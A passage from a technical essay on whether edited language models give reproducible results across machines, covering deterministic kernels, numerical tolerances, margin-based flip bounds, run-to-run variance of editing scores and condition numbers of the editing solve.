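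ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, the earlier FP32 method. But because it doesn't use tensor cores, its matrix multiplication still took longer than in TF32: 2.4 times as long for shapes typical of text generation, and 5.6 times as long for those typical of prompt processing, which is the work involved in forced-choice tests. ReproFuse also changes its settings when a batch exceeds 64 tokens, so processing seven ten-token prompts together may give different bits from processing six. Two testers would still have to batch their prompts in the same way to be sure of getting identical bits.

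Donaghy and colleagues designed their library, RepOps, to return identical bits on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and on x86 and ARM processors, for training as well as inference. Where the hardware differs, RepOps follows one convention on every device. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere. Its random numbers depend only on the seed and on each number's position in the sequence, not on how many cores run the computation.

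They used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. They released the model with its training data, a hash for every training step, and a tool that replays any step on a single machine and compares the result. Training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than in ordinary PyTorch, depending on the number of machines, and computing the hashes added about six seconds to each step. Those figures are for a version that uses 8-bit integers for much of its arithmetic. In BF16, which is closer to how people edit models, RepOps was about 12 times slower on one machine.

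Integer arithmetic is another way to get identical bits, because a sum of integers is exact in any order as long as the total does not overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (Karim, 2026) presents tritify, a program that converts a model's weights to integers of about 19 bits and runs the whole forward pass without floating-point numbers, using lookup tables for functions such as the exponential. An unedited Qwen model with half a billion parameters gave logits with the same SHA-256 hash on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD x86 processor. Karim demonstrated identical bits between a CPU and a GPU only for a single matrix multiplication.

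Karim does not claim that the integer model is faster and does not time it against optimised floating-point software, so any slowdown is unknown. The conversion also changes some predictions. The integer model's top prediction matched that of a floating-point reference at 509 of 512 positions, so about 0.6% of predictions changed in this small sample. That is not far below the roughly 1% that changed with batch size in a Qwen model of the same size in BF16. Those changes came from the kind of rounding differences that the conversion is meant to remove. The integer version of an edited model would therefore need its own tests.

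### What an edit needs

None of these experiments used an edited model, but the methods should work equally well on a shipped edit, because the floating-point methods fix the reduction order by matrix shape and an edit changes only the values in a weight matrix. Checking the weights is even easier, since an outsider can hash each matrix of the edited model on any machine and confirm that only the declared layers differ from the original.

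A recomputed edit needs identical bits at every stage of the editing procedure, and the available tools cover only some of them.

| Stage | What has to match | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering key statistics | Forward pass, then a long sum over the keys | RepOps; ReproFuse for the linear layers |
| Searching for the target value | Forward and backward passes, optimiser, random texts | RepOps |
| Solving the matrix equation | Linear solve; also an eigendecomposition in AlphaEdit | None demonstrated |
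| Storing the new weights | Rounding of each weight | Any software with a fixed rounding rule |
| Running the tests | Forward pass | All five, on the hardware each one supports |

The search for the target value needs a backward pass, which works back from the loss to find how each entry of the trial vector should change. Deterministic inference software does not cover the backward pass. Some versions of FlashAttention, a common attention routine, add up their gradients in whatever order the cores finish. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a popular version that avoids this needs 40% more arithmetic and makes the result repeatable only on one machine. RepOps handles the backward pass and the optimiser across different hardware, although Donaghy and colleagues used it to pretrain a model rather than to edit one.

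These tools still don't cover the matrix solve or the eigendecomposition, probably because their designers had inference and pretraining in mind, which normally involve neither. A solver that returns identical bits looks feasible. Cholesky factorisation, a standard method for the kind of matrices that ROME and MEMIT invert, uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots. IEEE 754 fixes the rounding of all five, so a program that performed them in a set order would get the same answer on any compliant processor. Eigendecomposition is harder to reproduce because the usual algorithms repeat a step until the remaining error is small enough, and every rounding has to match for two machines to stop at the same point.

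Until someone builds and tests such software, a team could compute the inverse or the projection matrix once and publish it with a hash. The edit would then be partly shipped and partly recomputed by others. If the team also published a hash for each stage, as OPEN-1B does for each training step, an outsider could find the first stage at which two recomputed edits differ.

### Objections and replies

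Losing a quarter to a third of its throughput is a serious expense for a company that serves millions of users. Someone editing a model loses less, because only the computation and testing of the edit have to be deterministic. If RepOps made MEMIT's search for 10,000 target vectors twelve times slower, the search would take a little over three days instead of six and a half hours, which is inconvenient but acceptable for an important edit. LLM-42 similarly limits most of the overhead of determinism to the requests that need it.

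Dependence on vendors is harder to answer. RepOps is proprietary, so reproducing its bits requires one company's library. The code for ReproFuse is public, but Cooper and colleagues warn that some of its behaviour reflects one version of the Triton compiler rather than any specification, and they have not tested it on other vendors' chips. ReproFuse also always fuses a multiplication with the addition that follows, while RepOps never does. Either convention can give consistent results across machines, but two labs that chose differently could get different bits from the same weights. "Identical everywhere" therefore means identical wherever people run the same software, and a published hash is of little use without that software's name and version.

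A result that is identical on every machine can still depend on an arbitrary choice of reduction order. A specificity item with a margin of a millionth of a nat might pass under one order and fail under another that is equally valid. Fixing the first order makes the item pass everywhere but does not widen the margin. ReproFuse and LayerCast, which add the same FP32 numbers in different orders, differed by one or two correct answers per benchmark on a Llama model. Repeating either method would never reveal that uncertainty. Reporting margins along with the hash would reveal it, as would deliberately changing the reduction order and counting the flips. Deterministic software makes the second experiment cleaner because nothing else varies.

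Matching bits don't show that a computation is correct. In an early version of OPEN-1B's training, a faulty attention kernel returned gradients of zero for part of the model, and replaying those steps would have reproduced the zeros exactly. Donaghy and colleagues found the fault because another measurement drifted upwards during training.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, object to the goal itself. They argue that a language model defines a probability distribution over possible answers, and that a single deterministic answer hides the rest. They report that models which look perfectly reliable on standard prompts often fail on paraphrased or reordered ones, and that some rare, dangerous answers appear only when testers draw many samples. This matters for edits because a model that outputs "Rome" under greedy decoding might output "Paris" in three out of ten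 random samples, and a test that checks only the greedy answer would record a complete success.

This is a good argument against testing one answer per prompt, but not against identical arithmetic. A tester can paraphrase prompts under any arithmetic, and can also make random sampling reproducible. SGLang's deterministic mode derives its random numbers from a seed, so the same prompt and seed always give the same answer, and a tester can run a hundred seeds to see the range. A forced-choice test avoids part of the problem because it compares probabilities directly. Variation from rounding is not a substitute for sampling, because the number of Feynman answers that said "New York City" depended on how the server happened to batch the requests as well as on the probability the model gave to those words. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and they accept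 that bitwise determinism is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits.

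## The view that agreement within a numerical tolerance is enough

For decades, scientists have worked without requiring bit-identical results. Two programs that simulate the airflow over a wing rarely agree in the last digit, and engineers accept both if the difference is far too small to affect the design. On this view, an edited model's numbers on two machines likewise need only agree within a stated tolerance, small enough that the model's answers stay the same.

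The practical argument for a tolerance is that each machine can keep its own kernels. Higher-precision arithmetic shrinks the differences between machines whatever order they add numbers in, so the approach doesn't depend on one company's library or compiler version. The evidence that it works comes from unedited language models.

### Computing in FP32 with LayerCast

Most of the rounding error in a BF16 model arises between kernels. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, found that most kernels do their internal arithmetic in FP32 and lose precision when they round the result to BF16 for the next kernel. They confirmed this by running models in FP32 and cutting every kernel's output to a chosen number of significand bits. On 200 medical questions, the share of answers that changed fell as they kept more bits and came close to zero well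 before they kept all 23.

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast avoids that loss by doing all the computation in FP32. To save memory, it stores the weights of the linear layers in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one matrix at a time, just before each multiplication. The conversion only appends zeros, so it introduces no error. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than running the whole model in FP32. Across runs on two or four A100s with three batch sizes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored between 86.6% and 86.8% on MATH500 under LayerCast, compared with 85.4% to 88.6% in BF16.

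Cooper and colleagues tested it harder, by comparing results across the A100, L40S and H100. The generated text matched on every problem in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other five, at most 0.51% of problems diverged. With BF16, 31–100% diverged. Yet the gap between the top two logits was bit-identical at only 4.0% of token positions between the A100 and the L40S, and at 2.3% when the comparison involved the H100. Two machines can therefore compute different values at nearly every token position and still generate almost identical text, which is the best evidence for this view.

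FP32 arithmetic is slower because it can't use a GPU's fast 16-bit circuits. When Zhu and colleagues tested five models and three GPUs under a heavy load of simultaneous requests, LayerCast took 4.2 to 13.1 times as long per token as BF16.

### HEAL: most of the precision at twice the time

Zhu and colleagues designed HEAL (Hybrid Error ALleviation) to get close to FP32 precision on the fast 16-bit circuits. It keeps the model's running state in FP32 and changes the two most compute-intensive operations.

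For matrix multiplication, HEAL splits each FP32 input into two FP16 numbers, a main part and a remainder. If the input is 1.0003, the main part is 1, because FP16 numbers just above 1 are 0.00098 apart. An ordinary FP16 model would lose the remaining 0.0003. HEAL multiplies this remainder by 1,024 so that FP16 can hold it accurately. It then multiplies both parts by the weights, divides the remainder's result by 1,024 and adds the two results.

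A model stores attention data for every token it has processed, and FP32 would double the memory this takes. HEAL instead stores the data as 16-bit integers with shared scale factors. Evenly spaced integers represent this data more accurately than floating-point numbers of the same size, because a floating-point format uses some of its bits to cover very large and very small values, which the data mostly doesn't contain.

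Zhu and colleagues tested five models on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions, using an A100, an H100 and AMD's MI300X. They counted a flip whenever a model's final answer differed from its FP32 answer on the H100. The table shows flip rates for one of the models, Qwen3-14B, averaged over the three GPUs.

| Method | Flip rate | A100, ms per token | H100 | MI300X | Memory for weights and workspace |
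|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8.03% | 108 | 42 | 55 | 28.1 GiB |
| LayerCast in TF32 | 2.11% | 259 | 115 | 128 | 29.6 GiB |
| LayerCast in FP32 | 0.01% | 1,332 | 547 | 243 | 29.6 GiB |
| HEAL | 0.07% | 236 | 92 | 117 | 28.5 GiB |

Across all five models, HEAL's flip rate was 0.06–0.10% and BF16's was 8.0–16.5%. These rates measure disagreement with the FP32 reference rather than between machines, and two BF16 machines might both differ from the reference in the same way and agree with each other. HEAL's rates still limit how often its machines can disagree, because two GPUs can give different answers to a question only if at least one of them differs from the reference. An average of 0.10% over three GPUs means that any two of them disagree on at most about 0.3% of the questions, or 14 out of 4,500.

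Flips seem to decline steadily as error shrinks in the results of Zhu and colleagues, who instead describe a threshold of error below which answers are safe. On Qwen3-14B, the typical error in the model's last internal state was about 45 times smaller under HEAL than in plain FP16, and flips were about 55 times rarer. That fits the proportional relationship that Cooper and colleagues found, so no level of precision rules out flips in advance.

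Raising the precision of only part of a model is less reliable. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 and FP16 runs on the same GPU and recomputed the output layer in FP32 whenever the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart. This increased running time by less than 4% and, on one type of GPU, 22–36% more prompts gave identical text in both formats. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more. Extending FP32 to earlier layers reduced agreement from 63% to 44%. Zhu and colleagues likewise concluded that correcting the one or two worst layers would not be enough.

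LayerCast is usually practical for testing an edit, since a few thousand forced-choice prompts take little compute compared with serving the public. LayerCast and HEAL can both reduce the differences that arise when two machines test the same weights. But neither computes an edit, so they don't address the differences that the target search and the matrix solve introduce when an edit is recomputed.

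### What to compare

A claim that two copies of an edit "agree within tolerance" could refer to their weights, logits or output probabilities. Each comparison supports a different conclusion about behaviour.

For a recomputed edit, the natural comparison of weights is the relative difference between the two updates:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_A - \Delta_B \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_A \rVert}$$

$\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ are the matrices that the edit adds on machines A and B, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ measures a matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the difference between the updates by the size of the whole edited matrix would understate the discrepancy. If the original matrix has size 100, each update has size 1 and their difference has size 0.1, the discrepancy is 10% of the edit but only about 0.1% of the edited matrix.

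A small difference in weights limits the difference in the edited layer's output, which for a key $k$ is at most $\lVert \Delta_A - \Delta_B \rVert\,\lVert k \rVert$, apart from rounding during the multiplication. This bound doesn't limit the difference's effect on later layers. The effect also depends on the direction of the weight difference. A 1% discrepancy along the keys of the test prompts could flip several items, while one of the same size in a direction that no prompt uses would change nothing. For a shipped edit, the weight difference is zero by construction, so it doesn't show how the two test runs compare.

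Logits are closer to the test result. The tester runs the same prompts on both machines and records the largest change in any logit that the test compares:

$$\varepsilon = \max \lvert z^{A} - z^{B} \rvert$$

This number can rule out flips on the prompts it covers. It guarantees nothing about other prompts.

To compare whole output distributions, a tester can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over every token $t$ in the vocabulary:

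$$D = \sum_t p_A(t)\,\ln\frac{p_A(t)}{p_B(t)}$$

The divergence $D$ is zero when the two distributions are identical. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome differs between the machines by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. If $D$ is 0.000002, the chance that a randomly sampled next token is "Rome" differs by at most 0.001. This bound is useful for tests that sample answers, but the result of a forced-choice test can flip with almost no divergence. If the two improbable answers from the earlier example (0.00102 and 0.00100) swap probabilities on machine B and nothing else changes, $D$ is only 0.0000004, yet the item changes from pass to fail. Averaging $D$ over many prompts can also hide a large change on one prompt.

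### From a tolerance to a test result

The margin rule given earlier uses the largest logit change, $\varepsilon$. An answer that leads by $g_A$ on machine A leads by at least $g_A - 2\varepsilon$ on machine B, so no item with a margin above $2\varepsilon$ can flip. If the wrong answer leads on such an item, the item fails on both machines. For answers of several tokens, the rule works if $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in an answer's summed token log-probabilities instead of in a single logit.

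The rule is conservative because it is based on the case where the two logits move in opposite directions. Du and colleagues point out that only the difference between the logits' shifts can cause a flip. If both logits rise by 0.05, the margin stays the same.

Suppose a team edits a model, runs 2,000 forced-choice items on machine A and publishes the margin of each one. 1,700 items (85.0%) pass. The team has set a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, so any margin above 0.1 is safe.

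- 1,960 items have margins above 0.1. One with a margin of 0.30, for instance, would still have at least 0.20 on any machine within the tolerance.
- 40 items have margins of 0.1 or less. One with a margin of 0.06 could end up at −0.04, so the tester has to check each of these individually.

Suppose 22 of the 40 passed on machine A. Before running them on machine B, the tester knows that the total number of passes there must lie between 1,678 (83.9%), if all 40 fail, and 1,718 (85.9%), if all 40 pass. The tester runs the 40 items on machine B and finds that two have changed from pass to fail and one from fail to pass, so the total is 1,699, or 84.95%.

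All of this depends on the tolerance holding for the 1,960 items that nobody reran. A tester who has run all 2,000 items on both machines can check that, but can also count the flips directly and doesn't need the rule. The rule saves work when $\varepsilon$ comes from a smaller set of calibration prompts, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that no other prompt shifts by more than $\varepsilon$.

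The value of $\varepsilon$ must be larger than a typical shift. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a model to widen its margins to twice a high quantile of the measured noise, a level that most shifts stay below. This reduced token flips by 35% and cut the share of diverging outputs from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Some flips remained because the training encouraged wider margins but didn't enforce them, and because the largest shifts were as large as before. Another drawback for an edited model is that the extra training would change its weights again.

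The number of doubtful items depends on numerical precision. In the BF16 measurements described earlier, about one position in a thousand shifted by more than 0.375, so a safe cut-off would have to exceed that. Under LayerCast, the median shift between GPUs was below 0.0001. If the largest shift were small enough to allow a cut-off of 0.001 instead of 0.1, and margins near zero were evenly spread, the 40 doubtful items in the example would fall to an average of 0.4 per test set.

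### Choosing the tolerance in advance

Critics can object that any two results agree within some tolerance, so a team that sets its tolerance after seeing the results can always report agreement. For example, it could set a tolerance of 0.1 if the largest logit difference were 0.08, or 0.5 if the difference were 0.4.

This is a serious objection to a tolerance chosen after the results are in. A team can avoid the problem by stating the measure, the prompts and the limit before running the second machine. It also needs a reason for the limit. It could derive the limit from the margins on the first machine. For example, if it is willing to recheck 40 items and every other margin exceeds 0.1, it needs a tolerance of 0.05 or less. Alternatively, it could run the unedited model on both machines first. If that model's logits differ by at most 0.03 on the test prompts and the edited model's differ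 by 0.2, the machines alone are unlikely to account for the difference, and the team should look for a fault in the recomputed edit or a prompt on which the edit has made the model more sensitive.

Publishing every margin also helps, because readers who distrust the team's tolerance can apply their own. But testing a fixed set of prompts can't rule out a hidden second edit that affects only other prompts, whatever the tolerance. When an edit is shipped, the recipient can guard against this by checking the hash of the weights and applying the tolerance only to the outputs.

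### Generated text

Generated text is a harder case, because choosing each token involves a comparison and any of these comparisons may be nearly tied. The margin rule still applies in principle. If every token in a passage has a margin above $2\varepsilon$, machine B picks the same first token, then the same second token from the same context, and so on. To measure $\varepsilon$, a tester can feed machine A's text to machine B and compare the logits at each position, so that an early difference in token choice doesn't change the context for later positions.

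Few long passages pass this check in BF16. The table shows the chance that a passage contains no near-ties, assuming they occur independently at the rates Cooper and colleagues measured. Margins are in nats.

| Length of passage | No margin below 0.1 | No margin below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 99% | 99.99% |
| 200 tokens | 13% | 98% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0% | 37% |

With FP32 arithmetic, a tolerance can therefore cover most of the short passages that editing papers use to score fluency and consistency, but not most long chains of reasoning. Many passages that fail the check will still match, because a near-tie makes a flip possible but not certain.

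A flip also tends to come later when the arithmetic is more precise. In BF16, the texts that differed between GPUs diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. Under LayerCast, the averages ranged from 187 to 3,551 tokens, though some come from a single problem. A late flip leaves less text to change, but the tester still has to score both versions to know whether the result is the same.

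## The view that only the rates need to agree

On the third view of reproducibility, it is enough for the number of passes to agree closely, even if different items pass. A tester who has to score two different texts anyway could count passes instead of checking whether the texts match.

This view fits how editing papers present their results. They report the percentage of several thousand facts that a method inserts, and people cite them for that percentage, not for the result of a single edit such as the one about Gazi University. The view also fits how people use language models. Deployed models often draw each token at random, so a user can ask the same question twice on one machine and get two different answers, and only the frequency of each answer is stable.

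Another argument for this view is that a result isn't a finding about the methods if it depends on a chip's rounding. Suppose method X beats method Y by half a point on an A100 but loses by half a point on an H100 because the chips round differently. A second lab would probably notice the discrepancy if it reran the comparison on its own hardware, but not if it used software that gives bit-identical results on both chips.

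### The precedent from climate modelling

Climate scientists adopted a test of this kind for the Community Earth System Model, a simulator with about 1.5 million lines of code. Moving it to a new supercomputer changes the rounding. Because weather is chaotic, the simulated weather soon looks completely different, but its long-run statistics, the climate, should stay the same.

An older check set a tolerance on how fast a tiny temperature disturbance could grow in the first few days. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, explain that newer atmospheric code exceeded the tolerance within a few time steps, so the check no longer worked. Developers instead simulated about 400 years on the new machine and asked a senior climate scientist to approve the results. Baker and colleagues replaced this with a statistical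 test:

1. On a trusted machine, the developers simulate one year 151 times, changing the starting temperatures each time by a random amount of around $10^{-14}$.
2. They average 120 atmospheric variables over the globe and the year. Many of these averages rise and fall together, so the developers convert them into uncorrelated components and record how much the first 50 vary across the 151 runs.
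3. A user simulates one year three times on the new machine.
4. The new machine fails if at least three components each fall more than two standard deviations from the mean in at least two of the three runs. A machine with no real difference would fail about 0.5% of the time.

All five changes that should have been harmless, such as a different compiler, passed. Ten of 11 deliberate changes to the model's settings failed, as they should have. Of nine other machine set-ups, six passed and three failed narrowly. Baker and colleagues repeated the test on two of those three, found that some repetitions passed and others failed, and concluded that they needed to understand the variation between machines better, since all 151 reference runs came from one machine. The test is still in use. Its documentation, ESMCI's *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)*, recommends it for new machines and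 compilers and covers a version that needs only nine time steps.

An editing team could do something similar by recomputing an edit many times on a trusted machine and checking whether a few runs on the new machine have success rates within the same range. The team would have to decide what to vary between the reference runs. Baker and colleagues made only changes the size of a rounding error. Changing the random seed or the order of the edits can shift the rates much more, which makes the test more lenient. If rates on the trusted machine vary by two points from seed to seed, the test will probably miss a software fault that lowers them by one point.

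### Items, runs and environments

A success rate depends on the test items, the editing run, and the environment. Editing runs differ in their random seeds, the short random texts used in the search for target values, and the order in which they insert facts.

Suppose a team carries out $R$ editing runs in each of $E$ environments and tests every run on the same $n$ items. If the three sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average success rate $\bar r$ is

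$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{ER} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{E}$$

where $\sigma_I$, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations between items, runs and environments. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error of the average. More runs don't shrink the first term, because testing the same items again adds no new ones. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this rule: it covers three runs that process the same 100 requests in different orders, and it summarises them run by run instead of treating them as 300 independent requests.

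Here is an invented example in percentage points. A test has 10,000 items and about 96% pass, which gives an item error ($\sigma_I/\sqrt{n}$) of 0.2. The standard deviation is 1.0 between runs and 0.5 between environments. One run on one machine then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.1$$

An error bar based only on variation between items would be ±0.2, less than a fifth of the real uncertainty. Editing results are commonly reported this way. For instance, the ± values in Suresh and Hariharan's rerun of AlphaEdit are standard errors over 2,000 cases and don't include variation between runs.

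| Design | Item variance | Run variance | Environment variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run on 1 machine | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.14 |
| 5 runs on 1 machine | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 15 runs on 1 machine | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 5 runs on each of 3 machines | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 1 run on each of 15 machines | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The last three designs all use 15 runs, and dividing those runs among more machines reduces the error. But with one run per machine, the team can't tell how much of the variation comes from the machines and how much from the runs. With five runs on each of three machines, the team can separate the two, although three machines give only a rough estimate of the variation between machines.

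Even then, the team can't read the environment's effect directly from the spread of the averages. With five runs per machine, the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points ($1.0/\sqrt{5}$) even if the machines had no effect, so the team first has to subtract that variance from the variance of the averages. Yuan and colleagues warn of a similar problem in tests of unedited models, where reported standard deviations combine the model's own uncertainty with numerical variation. They recommend sampling answers in several runs and reporting the mean with error bars.

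The formula applies to recomputed edits. When a team sends one edit to 15 machines, they all test the result of the same editing run, so the run variance stays at 1.00 and the standard error for a claim about the method is still 1.03. For a claim about that edit alone, the run variance does not apply and the standard error is 0.24.

The formula also treats the machines as a random sample of all the machines people might use. In practice, a lab tests the chips it owns, often from one manufacturer, so the result may not apply to the chips other people use.

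### How much editing scores vary between runs

Some recent editing papers report results for several seeds. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) inserted 975 CounterFact facts into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using AlphaEdit and their own method, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the model's other predictions. For each of three seeds, they reshuffled the facts and restarted the random parts of the search for target values. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) fine-tuned one layer of a similar model on 3,000 facts, using three seeds to vary the random parts of training, such as the order of the facts. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds.

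| Method and dataset | Edit's own prompt | Rephrased prompts | Neighbouring or unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact (Yang and colleagues) | 99.69 ± 0.10 | 90.17 ± 0.75 | 73.75 ± 0.30 |
| FisherEdit, CounterFact (Yang and colleagues) | 99.79 ± 0.21 | 92.68 ± 0.70 | 73.91 ± 0.16 |
| KLOD, CounterFact (Jeong and colleagues) | 99.72 ± 0.02 | 46.76 ± 1.01 | 46.51 ± 1.98 |
| KLOD, ZsRE (Jeong and colleagues) | 99.90 ± 0.02 | 87.39 ± 0.47 | 86.38 ± 0.33 |

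The KLOD scores are much lower on CounterFact partly because Jeong and colleagues scored the model's top predictions instead of using forced-choice tests. The score on the edit's own prompt is close to 100% in all four rows, and in three of them it varies less than the other scores. The run deviations on the other prompts range from 0.16 to 1.98 points, so the invented example's run deviation of 1.0 is realistic. The example's item error of 0.2 is small for this field. With 975 edits, the item error on AlphaEdit's rephrased prompts would be between about 0.7 and 1 point, roughly the same as the variation between runs.

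A single run can mislead readers about a method's strengths. The main comparison by Yang and colleagues uses one run, with the facts in the dataset's original order. In that run, FisherEdit beat AlphaEdit by 2.43 points on specificity and 0.77 on generalization. Averaged over the three shuffled runs, its lead was only 0.16 points on specificity but 2.51 on generalization. FisherEdit had the higher average score in all three shuffled runs, so the overall ranking held.

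Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 0.75 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.7. For this reason, *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) does not estimate the variance between seeds from three runs. Anand also notes that MEMIT and AlphaEdit, as used in that study, return identical results for every seed unless the order of the edits changes. Identical results from changing only the seed are therefore not evidence that a method is reproducible.

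The effect of edit order varies widely. Anand measured how much editing damages a model's ability to judge when to trust a retrieved document. On a Qwen model, two orders of the same 1,000 MEMIT edits increased the error measure by 0.102 and 0.107. On a Mistral model edited with a light form of fine-tuning, three orders increased it by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. *EAMET* (2025) describes an editing method whose CounterFact scores barely changed when its developers shuffled 10,000 facts. Shuffling lowered its efficacy on ZsRE by about 2%, probably because the original order kept facts about the same subject together.

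At the other extreme, *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) compares three orders of the same facts and finds that scores differed by 28.07 points for AlphaEdit after 1,500 edits and by 34.35 for MEMIT after only 300. Two of the orders sorted the facts by difficulty, so random shuffles would probably differ less. The paper's remedy rescales each target vector to a fixed length, which prevents the edited weights from growing with every edit. It cut the differences to 2.77 and 0.38 points. Run variance therefore depends on the method and the number of edits, and a team can't borrow a figure from someone else's paper. (An older example, *LEMoE* (2024), found swings of more than 20 points between orders, but in a method that adds new modules to the model instead of changing its existing weights.)

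None of these experiments compared machines, so the environment deviation for an edited model is unknown. The closest comparison comes from Yuan and colleagues, who measured a standard deviation of just under one point for unedited models on MATH500 in BF16. Forced-choice scores should vary less, but scores on small test sets can vary more. Pazienza found that the success rate of AlphaFold 3's final predictions on 60 protein complexes differed by up to 6.7 points between platforms, a difference of four successful predictions.

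### Equal rates with different failures

The main objection to this view is that some edits have to work on particular prompts. Suppose a company edits a model so that it no longer reveals a phone number it memorised in training, then tries the same 1,000 prompts designed to extract the number on two machines. Ten prompts succeed on each machine, so the edit passes 99.0% of the tests on both, but only four of the ten are the same.

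| | Pass on B | Fail on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass on A** | 984 | 6 |
| **Fail on A** | 6 | 4 |

If the company tested only on machine A and blocked the ten prompts that failed there, six other prompts would still reveal the number on machine B, so agreement between the rates would not protect the people whose privacy depends on the edit.

Individual facts can be far less stable than averages. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment that removed facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from a model, one after the other, then tested a fact about the Colosseum that neither edit was meant to change. The model's loss on that fact was 0.85 nats (a probability of about 43%) with the edits in one order and 6.50 nats (about 0.15%) in the other. The difference came from the order of the edits, not the machine, but an average over many facts would hide a change from either cause.

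Agreement also covers only the rates that were measured. In Anand's experiments, after 1,000 edits, three of the five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Edit success still stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. Two labs could agree on both scores without noticing that their edits had ruined the model. The climate test has the same weakness. The one deliberate change that passed probably affected small-scale behaviour, such as rainfall extremes, but Baker and colleagues tested only global annual averages.

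A defender of rates can reply that a team can report matched flips as well. In the phone number example, the rates differ by zero and the flip rate is 1.2% (12 prompts out of 1,000). A team that publishes both figures hides nothing, and it can also list the 12 prompts. The team has to report the number of flips because a standard significance test for paired results won't show it. McNemar's test, which *Output Vector Editing* uses to compare methods on the same requests, checks only whether flips in one direction outnumber those in the other, so it gives no sign of a difference whether there are six flips each way or 300.

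This answers the objection for claims about a method, where the finding is about the rates and the flips measure the changes in individual results that the rates leave out. A safety edit needs a stricter rule, that every critical prompt pass on every machine where the company will run the model. The company should also ship the computed edit rather than recompute it, since a new editing run could change which prompts fail even on the same machine.

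If the deployed model samples its answers, the tester also has to sample each critical prompt many times on each machine and compare the failure rates. This applies the third view to one prompt at a time. If the model never reveals the number in 300 samples on a machine, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate there is below 1%. For untested prompts, the flip rate is only a rough guide. About 1% of similar prompts might change outcome on the new machine, and the company wouldn't know which ones.

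## Whether editing amplifies rounding differences

A tolerance works well when small differences between two machines' starting numbers stay small. They may grow when an edit is recomputed, because each edit involves a search and a matrix inversion, and a long series of edits repeats both thousands of times. If those steps magnify rounding differences, two machines whose keys agree to six digits could produce weights that agree to only one digit. Success rates might still match, since different weights can pass the same number of tests. Identical arithmetic avoids the problem because it leaves no difference to magnify.

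The evidence on whether editing amplifies rounding differences comes from the mathematics of the editing rules and from experiments on edited models. Those experiments varied the algorithm or the number of edits, but not the hardware.

### Error growth in a matrix solve

The solutions of some equations change a great deal when the inputs change only slightly. For example, the equations

$$x + y = 2, \qquad x + 1.0001\,y = 2.0001$$

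have the solution $x = 1$, $y = 1$. Raising 2.0001 to 2.0002, a change of 0.005%, gives $x = 0$, $y = 2$. The equations describe two almost parallel lines, so a tiny shift in one of them moves the crossing point a long way.

The condition number of a matrix measures this sensitivity. It is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which are the most and the least that the matrix can stretch a vector:

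$$\kappa(A) = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

For the two equations above, $\kappa$ is about 40,000. When a computer solves $Ax = b$ by a standard method, the relative error in $x$ is at most roughly $\kappa(A)\,u$, where $u$ is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Error if $\kappa$ = 1,000 | Error if $\kappa$ = 1,000,000 |
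|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 0.0005 | 50% | No correct digits |
| FP32 | 0.00000006 | 0.006% | 6% |
| FP64 (64-bit) | 0.00000000000000011 | One part in ten trillion | One part in ten billion |

A condition number of a million is only an illustration. The true value depends on the model, the layer and the text used to compute the key statistics. The error is also often well below the bound.

Solving in FP64 therefore adds protection for little extra compute, but it removes only the rounding error inside the solver. If two machines compute keys that differ by one part in 100,000 and $\kappa$ is 1,000, their solutions can still differ by 1%, even if both solve the equation exactly.

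The matrix inverse in the update can magnify an error in a key, but not an error in the target value. The update for a single fact is the product of a column, which is the residual $v_* - Wk_*$, and a row computed from the keys and the inverse. A 1% error in the residual therefore changes the update by 1%, while an error in a key has to pass through the inverse.

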